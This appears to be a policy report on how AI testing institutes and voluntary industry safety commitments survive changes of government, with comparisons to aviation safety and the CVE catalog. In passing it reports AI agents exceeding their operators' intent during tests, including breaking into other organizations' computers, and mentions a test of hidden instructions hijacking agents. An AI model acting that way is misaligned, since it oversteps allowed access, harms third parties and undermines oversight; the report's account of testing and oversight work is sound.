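The institute also has direct access to the prime minister's office through its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who was already the prime minister's AI adviser before Burnham took office. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would also be security adviser to Burnham's new AI taskforce. The US center had no such advocate in the White House when other agencies took over part of its role in June 2026. The British institute has grown while close to the prime minister's office, but that closeness would also make it easier for a prime minister to pressure it.

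The new government inherited an embarrassing incident at the institute. During the summer, an AI agent in one of the institute's tests went beyond what its operators had intended. In *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), Narayan told Parliament that the institute had deliberately given its test access to the internet. After detecting the incident, staff stopped all relevant activity, investigated and published the results. They are now adding stricter limits on internet access and monitoring evaluations in real time. The government could have used the incident to justify shrinking the institute, but less than seven weeks after Narayan's statement, the Treasury announced the extra £120 million.

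### When Washington held back the models

On September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Sean Cairncross, who runs that office, was among the officials who told the US center to pause its public reports in June. An administration official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

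Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model, and de Zoete acknowledged that the institute didn't have it. The institute had staff, money and a supportive prime minister, but it couldn't test the model because Anthropic, an American company, wouldn't provide it.

The administration had reversed the request by October 11, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, Narayan confirmed in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the institute was evaluating the latest models, after working with the developers and the US government.

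*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the loss of access at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption was probably longer, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the first report appeared.

They conclude that the institute can no longer take early access for granted and should depend on it less. They suggest, for example, that it help set standards for British firms that check AI systems, particularly in critical infrastructure. That work would be useful and harder for Washington to interrupt. But they acknowledge that it would need a political decision to widen the institute's mandate, and the government wouldn't learn from it what an unreleased American model can do.

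### The law that hasn't come

The institute is part of a government department and still depends on ministers' decisions, so they can move it to another department without asking Parliament to pass a law. It is now a little unclear which department it belongs to. In late November 2026 its website placed it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but by then Narayan worked from the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The website may be out of date.

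More than two years after Labour's promise, Parliament had not given the institute power to demand a model. Narayan wrote to a House of Commons committee chair in September 2026 that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but didn't promise a bill. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that at the Labour conference soon afterward, Narayan ruled out doing "a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

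Narayan argued that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a leading language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese quotes, called this an overstatement. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban. British copyright law also doesn't help the institute see models that American companies train in the United States.

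By October 12 Narayan's tone had changed. In a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), the minister promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The government was considering AI incidents as part of a cybersecurity bill, which is narrower than the law Labour had promised in 2024. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten gaps in British policy. The committee has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members.

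### Why Britain's institute did better

The British institute has about eight times the budget of the US center, so it can pay for more specialists and run more tests at once. That accounts for much of the difference in what the two can do, but not for why successive British governments kept funding their institute. In the United States, even OpenAI asked policymakers to give the center more funding and support, but the center's allocation was still $10 million in November 2026.

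British civil servants normally keep their jobs when the government changes, and only a small number of political advisers leave with their ministers. This also helps explain why the AI Security Institute didn't immediately lose its experts after an election. The US center's staff were civil servants too, but most were still on probation in early 2025 and had less job protection. The AI Security Institute describes its structure as unusual within government and designed to let it work like a startup. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with attracting top technical people despite paying less than private companies.

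Agreement between the parties probably mattered more than the money or the hiring, because both depended on it. A British government with a majority could have closed the institute as easily as Noem closed CIPAC. Labour instead renamed and expanded the institute it inherited from the Conservatives.

This explanation deserves some caution. No British government has yet come to power wanting to weaken the institute, so nobody knows how well it would resist one. The US center also survived a change of party, and its worst setbacks came from rivalry inside one administration. Britain may have had less of that rivalry because it has few leading AI developers of its own, and the institute's early tests give ministers knowledge and influence they couldn't easily get elsewhere. The US government has the companies on its own soil, and several of its powerful agencies want to deal with them.

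Burnham's government has also given AI work to new bodies, including a £100 million biosecurity lab and a £70 million center that will look for software flaws in infrastructure. So far, the institute's funding has also increased. If budgets tighten, the new bodies could compete with it for money.

### Canada, Japan and South Korea

These institutes also survived after the leaders who founded them left office, but there is much less evidence about them than about Britain's. It establishes their names and hosts through 2025, but not how their budgets, staff or tests changed, or how they fared in 2026.

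| | Leader at founding | Later leaders, through 2025 | Change of party? | Host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada (November 2024) | Justin Trudeau | Mark Carney | No | The federal innovation department |
| Japan (February 2024) | Fumio Kishida | Shigeru Ishiba, then Sanae Takaichi | No | A government technology agency |
| South Korea (November 2024) | Yoon Suk Yeol | Lee Jae-myung | Yes | A state-funded research institute |

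Canada's AI safety institute started four months before Mark Carney replaced Justin Trudeau as prime minister in March 2025, and had a budget of C$50 million over five years. Both men are Liberals, so the transition tested the institute less than a change of party would have. Carney's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said Canada had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation, but the institute kept its name. In July 2025 it joined a British-led program that funds alignment research.

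Japan replaced its prime minister twice in about a year. All three leaders came from the Liberal Democratic Party, although the third, Takaichi, governed with a different coalition partner. Japan's AI Safety Institute stayed inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which already worked on cybersecurity and technical standards. Being part of an established agency may help a small office last, since a new prime minister has little reason to reorganize the agency. Japan's case can't establish that this protected the institute, because the ruling party had no obvious wish to close it.

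South Korea is the strongest of the three cases. President Yoon declared martial law six days after the institute opened. The National Assembly impeached him within two weeks, and in June 2025 Lee, from the main opposition party, became president. The institute kept its name and stayed at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute.

South Korea also gave its institute a firmer legal basis than Britain or the United States did. During the crisis, in December 2024, the National Assembly passed a basic law on AI that permits, but does not require, the science minister to operate an AI safety institute. The law could have helped the institute through the transition, but so could the fact that Lee's party controlled the assembly that passed it. Lee was unlikely to object to an institute that his own party had just written into law.

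### The network and the joint tests

In November 2024 the US Commerce and State departments hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its ten members were the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia, France, Kenya, Singapore and the European Union. Their testers could compare methods and run the same tests on the same model, which shows whether differences between two teams' scores come from the model or from how they ran the test.

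In late 2025, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The British and American institutes had both already dropped "safety" from their own names. The new name suited an American administration that disliked talk of AI safety but wanted to shape technical standards. The network later published shared testing practices, so at least some of its technical work continued.

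The network can't make a company hand over a model, and no treaty obliges its members to stay. Its value depends on what the institutes choose to do together. Britain and the United States have had the closest partnership.

The partnership between the US and UK institutes has continued through a change of governing party in both countries. The Biden and Sunak governments agreed in April 2024 to test models together. Labour had taken power in Britain by the time the institutes ran their first joint tests of unreleased models late that year, on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Trump then took office in Washington, and both institutes changed their names. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described how the two institutes had found weaknesses in its safeguards. NIST lists another joint project in the summer of 2026.

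Within about three months of that project, the White House was asking American companies to withhold their newest models from the British testers. The technical partnership had survived two changes of governing party, but it could not continue without access to models, and it gave Britain no right to that access.

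## What keeps AI companies taking part when nothing obliges them?

Anthropic showed its models to the British institute and held one back when the White House objected in September 2026, though no law required it to do either. AI institutes depend on such voluntary choices, so how long they last depends partly on what companies get from taking part.

### Five possible motives

Companies rarely give all their reasons, but each likely motive predicts something different about their behavior:

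| Possible motive | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Expertise that only the government has | Companies seek tests that draw on secret knowledge of weapons |
| One point of contact | Companies lose interest when several agencies want to test |
| Credit with customers and the public | Companies advertise their participation, and join when people are worried |
| Advance warning of policy | Companies seek early drafts and a chance to comment |
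| Avoiding binding rules | Companies promise more when a law looks likely |

The first motive, access to government capabilities that companies lack, has fairly good support. OpenAI's June 2026 policy proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, lists government advantages that no private company can replicate, including classified intelligence, secure computing and expertise in defending against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI was asking Congress to fund the US center, so it had a reason to praise the government's abilities. But developers also give the center models with their safeguards removed, which they probably wouldn't do for good publicity alone.

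The evidence that companies take part for convenience is weaker. In June 2026 the center stopped being the single "front door" that OpenAI wanted, yet none of its five partners appears to have left.

Public credit and advance warning of policy probably both help keep companies taking part. OpenAI and Anthropic publicized the weaknesses that government testers had found in their safeguards, presumably because they thought the cooperation reflected well on them. They and Google also commented on a draft early-access framework that most of the industry never saw. It is harder to say whether they joined to get such a privilege.

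### How the threat of a law produces promises

Economists have studied the fifth motive mainly in pollution control. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modeled a company that can accept a voluntary agreement or refuse and risk a law. In its simplest form, the company accepts if

V ≤ p × L

where V is the cost of the voluntary agreement, L is the cost of complying with the law, and p is the chance that the law passes if the company refuses.

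A change of government can weaken a voluntary scheme, even if the scheme's terms stay the same, by making the law that companies want to avoid less likely. Suppose a law would cost a company $100 million a year and has a 40% chance of passing. The company should accept any agreement that prevents the law and costs up to $40 million a year. If an election brings in a government that dislikes regulation and the chance falls to 10%, the company should accept a cost of no more than $10 million a year.

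The threat of legislation also works better on a small industry. One chemical maker among a thousand can rely on the others to prevent a law, but legislators will notice if one of five leading AI developers refuses to take part.

Companies that join a program don't necessarily do better than those that stay out, though. The American chemical industry adopted the Responsible Care program in 1988, four years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The program had no real penalties for members that fell short. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than nonmembers.

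In 1991, the Environmental Protection Agency started a voluntary program that asked companies to halve their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 1995. Studies disagree about whether the program reduced releases. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that chemical companies that joined cut their releases more than they otherwise would have, and that the hope of avoiding costs under mandatory rules encouraged them to join. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can Voluntary Pollution Prevention Programs Fulfill Their Promises?*, attributed the decline in releases to a trend that was already under way.

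Researchers could make these comparisons because a separate law required factories to report their toxic releases, whether or not they had joined a voluntary program. No comparable record exists for AI developers, so outsiders may never know whether companies that sign a safety pact are any safer than those that don't.

### The 2023 promises under a new president

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments at the White House. They promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company test their models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft, and publish reports on what their models could do. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in 2024.

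The companies' commitments to the White House didn't depend on President Biden staying in office. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), companies said they intended to keep them until regulations covering the same issues came into force. But the July commitments covered only models more powerful overall than any the industry then had, so a developer could release a model that merely matched its best rival's without violating its commitments.

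The same study scored companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Scores were lowest for protection against theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Some may have had good security that they didn't describe, since publishing the details helps thieves, but the scores suggest that many of the promises were weak or impossible to check, regardless of who was president.

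Companies showed some signs of slipping on their commitments after January 2025. Anthropic removed a list of the Biden-era commitments from its website within weeks of the inauguration. After the change drew attention, the company said it still stood by them. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that March and took about three weeks to publish the accompanying safety document. Companies had been late with such documents before, so the election may not have caused the delay.

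Testing held up better than disclosure. Anthropic and OpenAI kept their agreements with the US center, and OpenAI's June 2026 proposal still cited the White House commitments as something to build on. The threat of legislation only partly explains this pattern. The chance of a federal law had fallen, and companies neglected some easy promises, but they continued the testing, which takes much more work, so they must have had other reasons for it.

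### The pact of September 2026

Six AI companies made a new set of promises to President Trump on September 29, 2026, after a summer in which several developers admitted that their models had broken into other organizations' computers during tests. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document signed by Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. All except xAI had also made the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft had made those commitments too, but did not sign the new document.

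Each company agreed to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from everyone above.

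The new pact is stronger than the 2023 commitments on internal management and weaker on telling outsiders anything:

| | July 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Experts test models | An auditor or evaluator checks the company's controls |
| Board oversight | Not included | A dedicated committee |
| Public reports on models | Included | Not among the four layers |
| Sharing risk information with government | Included | Not among the four layers |
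| Legal penalty for breaking the promise | None in the commitments | None in the pact |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. But Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes that the pact names no auditors, so each company can apparently pick its own.

Trump called the pact "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He also promised to name someone to oversee it. In early November the administration still hadn't said how it would monitor companies' compliance, the Associated Press reported in ABC News.

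*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that companies will enforce the accord by "policing each other" because their businesses are at stake. Companies do have some reason to expose a rival that breaks its commitments, but they may also prefer to keep quiet, since a scandal at one company increases the demand for laws that would bind them all.

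The pact is hard to explain as a response to a threat from Trump, because he promised on the same day not to restrict AI development. The pressure came from state legislation and lawsuits. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the pact as a stopgap while Congress is at an impasse and the states keep legislating. The article also reports that OpenAI faced a class action over its agent's break-in at Hugging Face, and that Anthropic had warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A company in court would want to show that an outside auditor had checked its controls.

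Some of the steps require little extra from the signatories because, as Rugaber and colleagues point out, the companies were already taking them or had promised to. That makes the pact easier to keep under the next president, but it also means that keeping it may not change much.

### Why OpenAI wants a bigger US center

OpenAI has asked the government to test its models more thoroughly, a request most industries don't make. The center's budget had stayed at $10 million for three fiscal years, according to FedScoop. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. In its June proposal, OpenAI doesn't name a sum but asks for enough money to evaluate the leading models, along with faster hiring, competitive pay and access to classified computers.

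OpenAI favors making the center's evaluations compulsory for the most capable models once the center has enough staff. The center could recommend changes but not stop a release. If it didn't finish an evaluation in time, the developer could release the model without penalty.

*Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive was in Washington that week, urging lawmakers to reject any requirement for federal approval before a release. The two requests are consistent with a desire to avoid stricter rules, because a well-funded tester that can't block a release weakens the case for a regulator that can. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of the proposal, also treats the lack of a veto as a central issue.

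Commentary quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* suggests another reason to prefer the center. It is a civilian agency that can do most of its testing openly, whereas a classified process could effectively become a license requirement.

By September OpenAI was asking for mandatory national rules before Congress adjourned. Writing for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) said that AI now "demands more than voluntary commitments". The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) is skeptical, arguing that a large laboratory already meets such rules while a smaller rival would need a whole new department to comply. Lehane's answer is to limit the rules to the handful of well-resourced companies at the frontier.

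Neither account establishes the motive. OpenAI's June proposal would also override state laws on the same risks, so the company would not have to comply with several different ones. But Lehane endorsed four more California bills, including some OpenAI had previously declined to support. A company that only wanted to avoid rules would not have needed to do that.

OpenAI's support matters more to the center than its motives. In its case for federal testing, OpenAI described the center as a body that Biden created and Trump strengthened. An ally that credits both parties is useful to an office that has to survive elections, but OpenAI's support has not yet brought the center a bigger budget.

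### Channels that need no government

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, five days after the first White House commitments. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Members fund the forum, as they do most information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs).

In March 2025, the forum announced that all six members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models, threats from people who misuse them, and worrying new abilities. For example, a developer that discovers a way around its own safeguards can warn the others, whose models may fail in the same way. That same month, the Department of Homeland Security closed CIPAC, a government channel for a different set of industries.

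The forum can't supply secret intelligence, and a company that wants to hide a problem can choose not to mention it. Its members are also competitors, and the antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats doesn't clearly cover everything they might want to discuss about safety. In a June proposal, OpenAI asked Congress for legal certainty on this point.

Outside evaluators offer a stronger check because they don't have to wait for a company to volunteer its problems. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organizations. The terms differ:

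| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who has a place inside | Six METR staff | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Like an employee's | Within a scope agreed for each organization |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto reports | The organizations publish independently |
| What the company can hold back | Narrow redactions | Confidential information, and it can ask for delays |

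Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound more secure than it is, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners, while Anthropic and OpenAI could presumably stop letting these evaluators in.

METR has shown that it will publish unwelcome findings. Five days after Anthropic's announcement, it released a review of the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment. METR tended to agree, but mostly because the models weren't capable enough, and it called the company's report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment. It also based part of its judgment on examples left out of the public version, so even a narrow redaction can hide something important.

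By then the US center had spent four months under an instruction to pause its public reports on models. During those months, outsiders learned more about Anthropic's safeguards from METR, a nonprofit, than from the government. If the center closed, METR would still have people who know how to examine a leading developer, including some already working inside one.

Private evaluators could also make the center easier to close, because a government that wants to save money can say they already do its job. The Trump administration similarly called part of MS-ISAC's work redundant. Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" on the day he declined to support new restrictions. There is no sign yet that he has used private evaluators as a reason to shrink the center, whose budget was flat long before they entered the field.

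Private channels probably do more to preserve continuity than to undermine it, as long as people don't mistake them for a full replacement. They can keep skilled evaluators working and findings being published through a hostile administration, but a company can't use them to learn how its model's answers compare with classified knowledge about nerve agents. They also depend heavily on METR, which works inside both companies, so a serious dispute with that one nonprofit would weaken two of the main checks at once.

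### When a company quarrels with the government

Voluntary schemes rest on the assumption that a company can refuse a request without suffering for it. In 2026, Anthropic got the "supply chain risk" label after refusing a different kind of request, to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Burns reportedly also lost the job of running the US center because of the dispute.

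Anthropic nevertheless stayed in the safety schemes. NIST renegotiated its testing agreement with the company instead of ending it. When Trump signed the June order on reviewing advanced models, Anthropic called the order "an important step" and said it looked forward to helping carry it out, according to Fortune (2026). In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the pact at the White House and then told reporters that AI had "very real risks".

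The government was reluctant to shut Anthropic out because the company's Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking and officials wanted to know what it could do. A smaller developer with an ordinary model would have had less protection. Anthropic also had reason to stay friendly, because during the year the administration made it suspend access to one of its models, which showed how much officials could do to a company outside any voluntary scheme.

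That makes it harder to infer the companies' motives from their behavior. There is no public evidence that the administration has punished a developer for refusing a safety test. But any developer that saw what happened to Anthropic that year would think carefully before being the first to refuse, and that caution may explain some of the cooperation that looks voluntary. A new president with different allies in the industry could shift the pressure from one company to another.

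## How can methods, data and skilled staff outlast the body that holds them?

Even if companies keep cooperating after a change of government, there may be nobody left in government who knows how to run the tests. A testing program needs methods, records of past results, access to models, experienced staff, and trust between people at the companies and agencies. A government can lose any of these while its testing office stays open, and some can survive after the office closes.

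Two older American programs have faced the same problem. Airlines and their regulator have worked on shared safety risks since 1997. A public catalog of software flaws has run since 1999, although it came within hours of losing its federal contract in April 2025.

### How airlines and their regulator choose what to fix

The Federal Aviation Administration formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) with the aviation industry. Its members included Boeing, Airbus, engine makers, airline associations and pilots' unions, according to a CAST overview. It aimed to cut the rate of fatal accidents in US commercial aviation by 80% by 2007.

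The work runs in a cycle:

1. Agree on causes. A joint team of government and industry experts studies accidents, incident reports and flight data until it can explain why a type of accident happens.
2. Choose fixes. The members pick the most promising changes to training, procedures or equipment, which they call safety enhancements.
3. Track adoption. Each enhancement has a timeline, someone responsible for it and a measure of success, according to the U.S. Aviation Safety Team, the body that now includes CAST.
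4. Check the results. Analysts look at new data to see whether the risk has fallen, and change the fix if it hasn't.

Airlines adopt the enhancements voluntarily. By 2018 there were more than 100 of them, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018).

One of the fixes corrected an earlier safety device, the cockpit system that warns pilots when they fly too close to the ground. These systems have almost eliminated one of the deadliest kinds of airline crash, but pilots reported alerts that seemed wrong or overcautious, and some had begun to ignore them. Analysts used the airlines' shared data to work out what set off the false alarms. CAST then adopted two enhancements, and reports of nuisance alerts fell.

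That data comes from the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS), which began around 2008. Airlines have reason not to give their regulator or their rivals a record of their pilots' mistakes, so MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, holds the data. It combines the airlines' records and removes identifying details before sharing the findings. By 2018 the program had data from operators accounting for 99% of US air carrier commercial operations.

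Keeping the data at MITRE, outside the FAA, also helps with continuity, because the data and the analysts stay there when a new president replaces the head of the FAA. The program still isn't financially independent, since MITRE does this work for the FAA.

The FAA also promises not to punish people for honest mistakes they report. In 2017 an airline crew landed on a taxiway instead of the runway and reported it voluntarily. Investigators learned from the crew that a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, leaving only the taxiway lights visible. A crew that feared for its licenses might have said much less, and the next crew could have made the same mistake.

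### Did CAST make flying safer?

The risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, slightly more than CAST's goal. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements*, a page on an aviation safety website, credits the fall to CAST's safety enhancements. The FAA more cautiously credits CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities".

The FAA's version is easier to defend. Almost every airline took part, so there is no similar group of American airlines outside the program to compare them with. Fatal crashes are also so rare that one accident can change a year's figure dramatically. Analysts measured the nuisance alerts before and after a specific fix, which is better evidence that the method works, though on a much smaller question.

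The low risk did persist through a change of president. *Increase Aviation Safety*, a government progress report, *Increase Aviation Safety* (2021), gives these deaths per 100 million people on board US-owned commercial carriers:

| Fiscal year | Deaths | Target: no more than |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.6 | 6.7 |
| 2017 | 0.3 | 6.4 |
| 2018 | 0.1 | 6.2 |
| 2019 | 0.65 | 5.9 |
| 2020 | 0.76 | 5.7 |

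Good data doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The voluntary safety reporting system had survived several governments by then, but Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, said the FAA had had access to three years of its reports and had not acted on them (AIN, 2025).

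CAST has worked through five changes of party in the White House, and nobody seems to have tried to close it. In recent years it joined teams for private planes, helicopters and drones in a new body, the US Aviation Safety Team. According to an FAA proposal (2025), the new body grew out of the data-sharing program's executive board, so the people who governed the data were part of the reorganization.

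The second Trump administration later strengthened the program's confidentiality. In October 2026 the FAA finalized an order that generally exempts information participants volunteer from freedom of information requests (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*). This protection can last indefinitely, unlike the protection under the 2015 sharing law. It doesn't cover crimes, deliberate falsification or reckless conduct, and the FAA can still publish findings that don't identify anyone.

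CAST is backed by enforcement powers that AI testing lacks. If an airline hasn't considered a risk that CAST identified, FAA inspectors can put it under closer surveillance, and the agency can ultimately revoke the airline's right to fly. Airlines volunteer their data to a regulator that already has power over them, so we can't infer from CAST's record how long a purely voluntary program would have lasted.

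### Two days in April 2025

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program gives each publicly known software flaw its own number, so a hospital, a software maker and a security agency can be sure they are discussing the same one. MITRE runs this program too, with money from CISA, and security products around the world depend on its records.

On April 15, 2025, MITRE vice president Yosry Barsoum warned the program's board that the contract would expire the next day. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) reported that existing records would stay online but MITRE would stop adding new ones. An archive without new records quickly loses its value because attackers often target the newest flaws.

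CISA used an option to extend the contract late that night, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). The extension lasted 11 months, until March 16, 2026, according to the contract documents in The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*. On April 16, several CVE board members also announced a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, that was ready to take over. They could move so fast because they had spent a year planning for it, according to eeNews Europe's *CVE Foundation pulls cybersecurity programme back from the brink*.

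The government had changed less than three months earlier, and CISA was facing deep cuts. A CISA official later blamed the delay on a broad review of the agency's contracts. But people close to the program told KrebsOnSecurity that its funding had been settled at the last minute before, so the new government probably made an existing weakness worse.

The program's many users probably helped save it. The same agency let MS-ISAC's agreement run out that September. MS-ISAC serves state and local governments, and has far fewer companies and countries to speak up for it than a catalog the whole software industry uses.

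A less noticed failure a year earlier did more lasting damage. NIST's National Vulnerability Database adds details to CVE records that help organizations decide what to fix first. In early 2024, with no change of president, its funding ran out. The database never shut down, but NIST stopped adding the details for many flaws. It still hadn't fully caught up in autumn 2025, according to CyberScoop's *Behind the struggle for control of the CVE program*.

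### The fallbacks, and where the catalog stands now

The scare produced or strengthened several alternatives:

| Fallback | Who runs it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| CVE Foundation | A US nonprofit whose founders include CVE board members | Was reconsidering its role by March 2026 |
| European Union Vulnerability Database | The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA | Online, but relies on CVE numbers |
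| GCVE, a separate numbering system | A computer security center in Luxembourg | Still adding standards and data sources in summer 2026 |
| Reserved CVE numbers | VulnCheck, a security company | A stock of numbers to use if the program faltered |

ENISA could act quickly because it had announced its database in June 2024 (heise online, *After the impending CVE blackout*). GCVE (2026) has kept developing its system, for example by adding rules for labeling flaw reports that AI helped write.

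Having several catalogs is also risky, because if two of them give the same flaw different numbers, a security team may count it twice, or patch it under one number and leave a warning open under the other. Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, told CyberScoop that a catalog loses almost all its usefulness once it fragments. The safest fallback is therefore one that can continue the same series of numbers, as VulnCheck's reserve would have done for a while.

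By early 2026 CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract. In January the CVE Board (2026) recorded in its minutes that funding would not run out in March and that planning extended well beyond that month. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that the program seems to have moved from leftover money to a protected line in CISA's budget. That account comes from unnamed sources and from Pete Allor, a board member who co-founded the CVE Foundation.

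Nobody outside CISA and MITRE can check the contract, because it is secret. A board member has repeatedly asked to see it and been refused. CyberScoop's sources gave estimates of its annual cost ranging from $25 million to $60 million. An organization that wanted to take over would have to guess the budget and what the contract requires MITRE to hand over.

The program has also become less dependent on one place. More than 530 organizations can now assign CVE numbers, and about a fifth of them are European, according to Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). If MITRE stopped work, these organizations would still employ people who know how to write records, though they would need somewhere to publish them. In November 2025, ENISA gained the power to bring in and supervise other numbering organizations.

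O'Flaherty (2026) reports in *CISA's CVE program shake-up* that the CVE program had published more than 67,000 records by mid-September 2026 and expected about 96,000 for the year, largely because AI now helps researchers find flaws. CISA is piloting a scheme that lets selected AI companies assign CVE numbers to flaws their own models find.

### Test software that anyone can run

AI testing already has something like CVE's open infrastructure. In May 2024 the British institute released Inspect, a free program for testing AI models, under a license that lets anyone copy and change it. The tester supplies a set of tasks, a way for the model to attempt them (such as a web browser or a command line) and a rule for scoring the answers. Inspect runs the tasks and saves a record of each attempt, so another team can repeat the test on a different model or check the first team's scoring.

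If the institute closed, existing copies of Inspect would still work. Someone would have to maintain it as AI systems changed, but several organizations have a reason to. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has moved its testing to Inspect. The US institute also used Inspect for a test of whether hidden instructions can hijack an AI agent, and released that test publicly in January 2025, just before the change of government.

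Written methods last in the same way. One NIST page still lists the US center's work under all three of its names, so a researcher can find guidelines drafted under the first name beside a draft from November 2026. The instruction to pause reports on models didn't remove methods that were already public.

Openness can make test scores less reliable, however. AI models learn from text on the internet, so a model may have seen the answers to any question that testers publish. A high score could then reflect memory more than ability. Testers usually compromise by publishing the software and keeping some of the questions private. But private questions can disappear along with the office that wrote them, so at least one other organization needs a copy.

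### Past results and access to models

Old test results may be the hardest thing to replace. A new team can rewrite a lost test, but once a developer withdraws an older model, nobody outside the company can test it again. Without the earlier scores, the team could measure what today's models can do but not how fast models are improving.

The simplest protection is for more than one party to keep the results. The joint tests by the British and American institutes in 2024 gave two governments a stake in the same findings. Companies can also keep using the data from their joint research with NIST. Their copies are a weaker safeguard for the public, though, because companies can choose which results to mention.

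AI testing appears to have no independent custodian like the one that holds the airlines' data. A nonprofit could collect results from all the leading developers and publish combined findings, but keeping the developers anonymous would be much harder than it is with airlines. The aviation program had 46 scheduled airlines in 2018, so a report that one of them had a problem revealed little about which one it was. The US center has agreements with five AI developers. If it reported that one unnamed model was unusually good at designing pathogens, journalists and competitors could probably identify the model.

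Such a custodian would also need a contract specifying who gets the data if its funding ends. CVE's experience suggests making that contract public so that a successor can prepare.

Access to unreleased models can't be archived. A tester has it only as long as the developer, and sometimes a government, allows it, as the British institute found in September 2026. The best protection so far has been giving several testers access under separate agreements, so that a dispute with one doesn't leave a model untested. METR's place inside Anthropic and OpenAI serves this purpose.

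Models that anyone can download are the exception, since a developer can't take back a copy. They also help a team stay in practice. The US center used much the same methods on successive Chinese models, including during months when it published no full evaluations of American ones.

### Skill that nobody wrote down

Some knowledge exists only in people's heads, and an organization may not notice what it has lost until it needs it. One example is Fogbank, a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. When the government needed more in the 2000s, it found that it had kept few records of how to make it and that almost all the experts had retired or left, as GAO reported in 2009. Engineers rebuilt the process, but at first the product wasn't good enough. The old method had introduced an impurity that turned out to be essential, and better records would not have mentioned it because the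 original workers hadn't known that it mattered.

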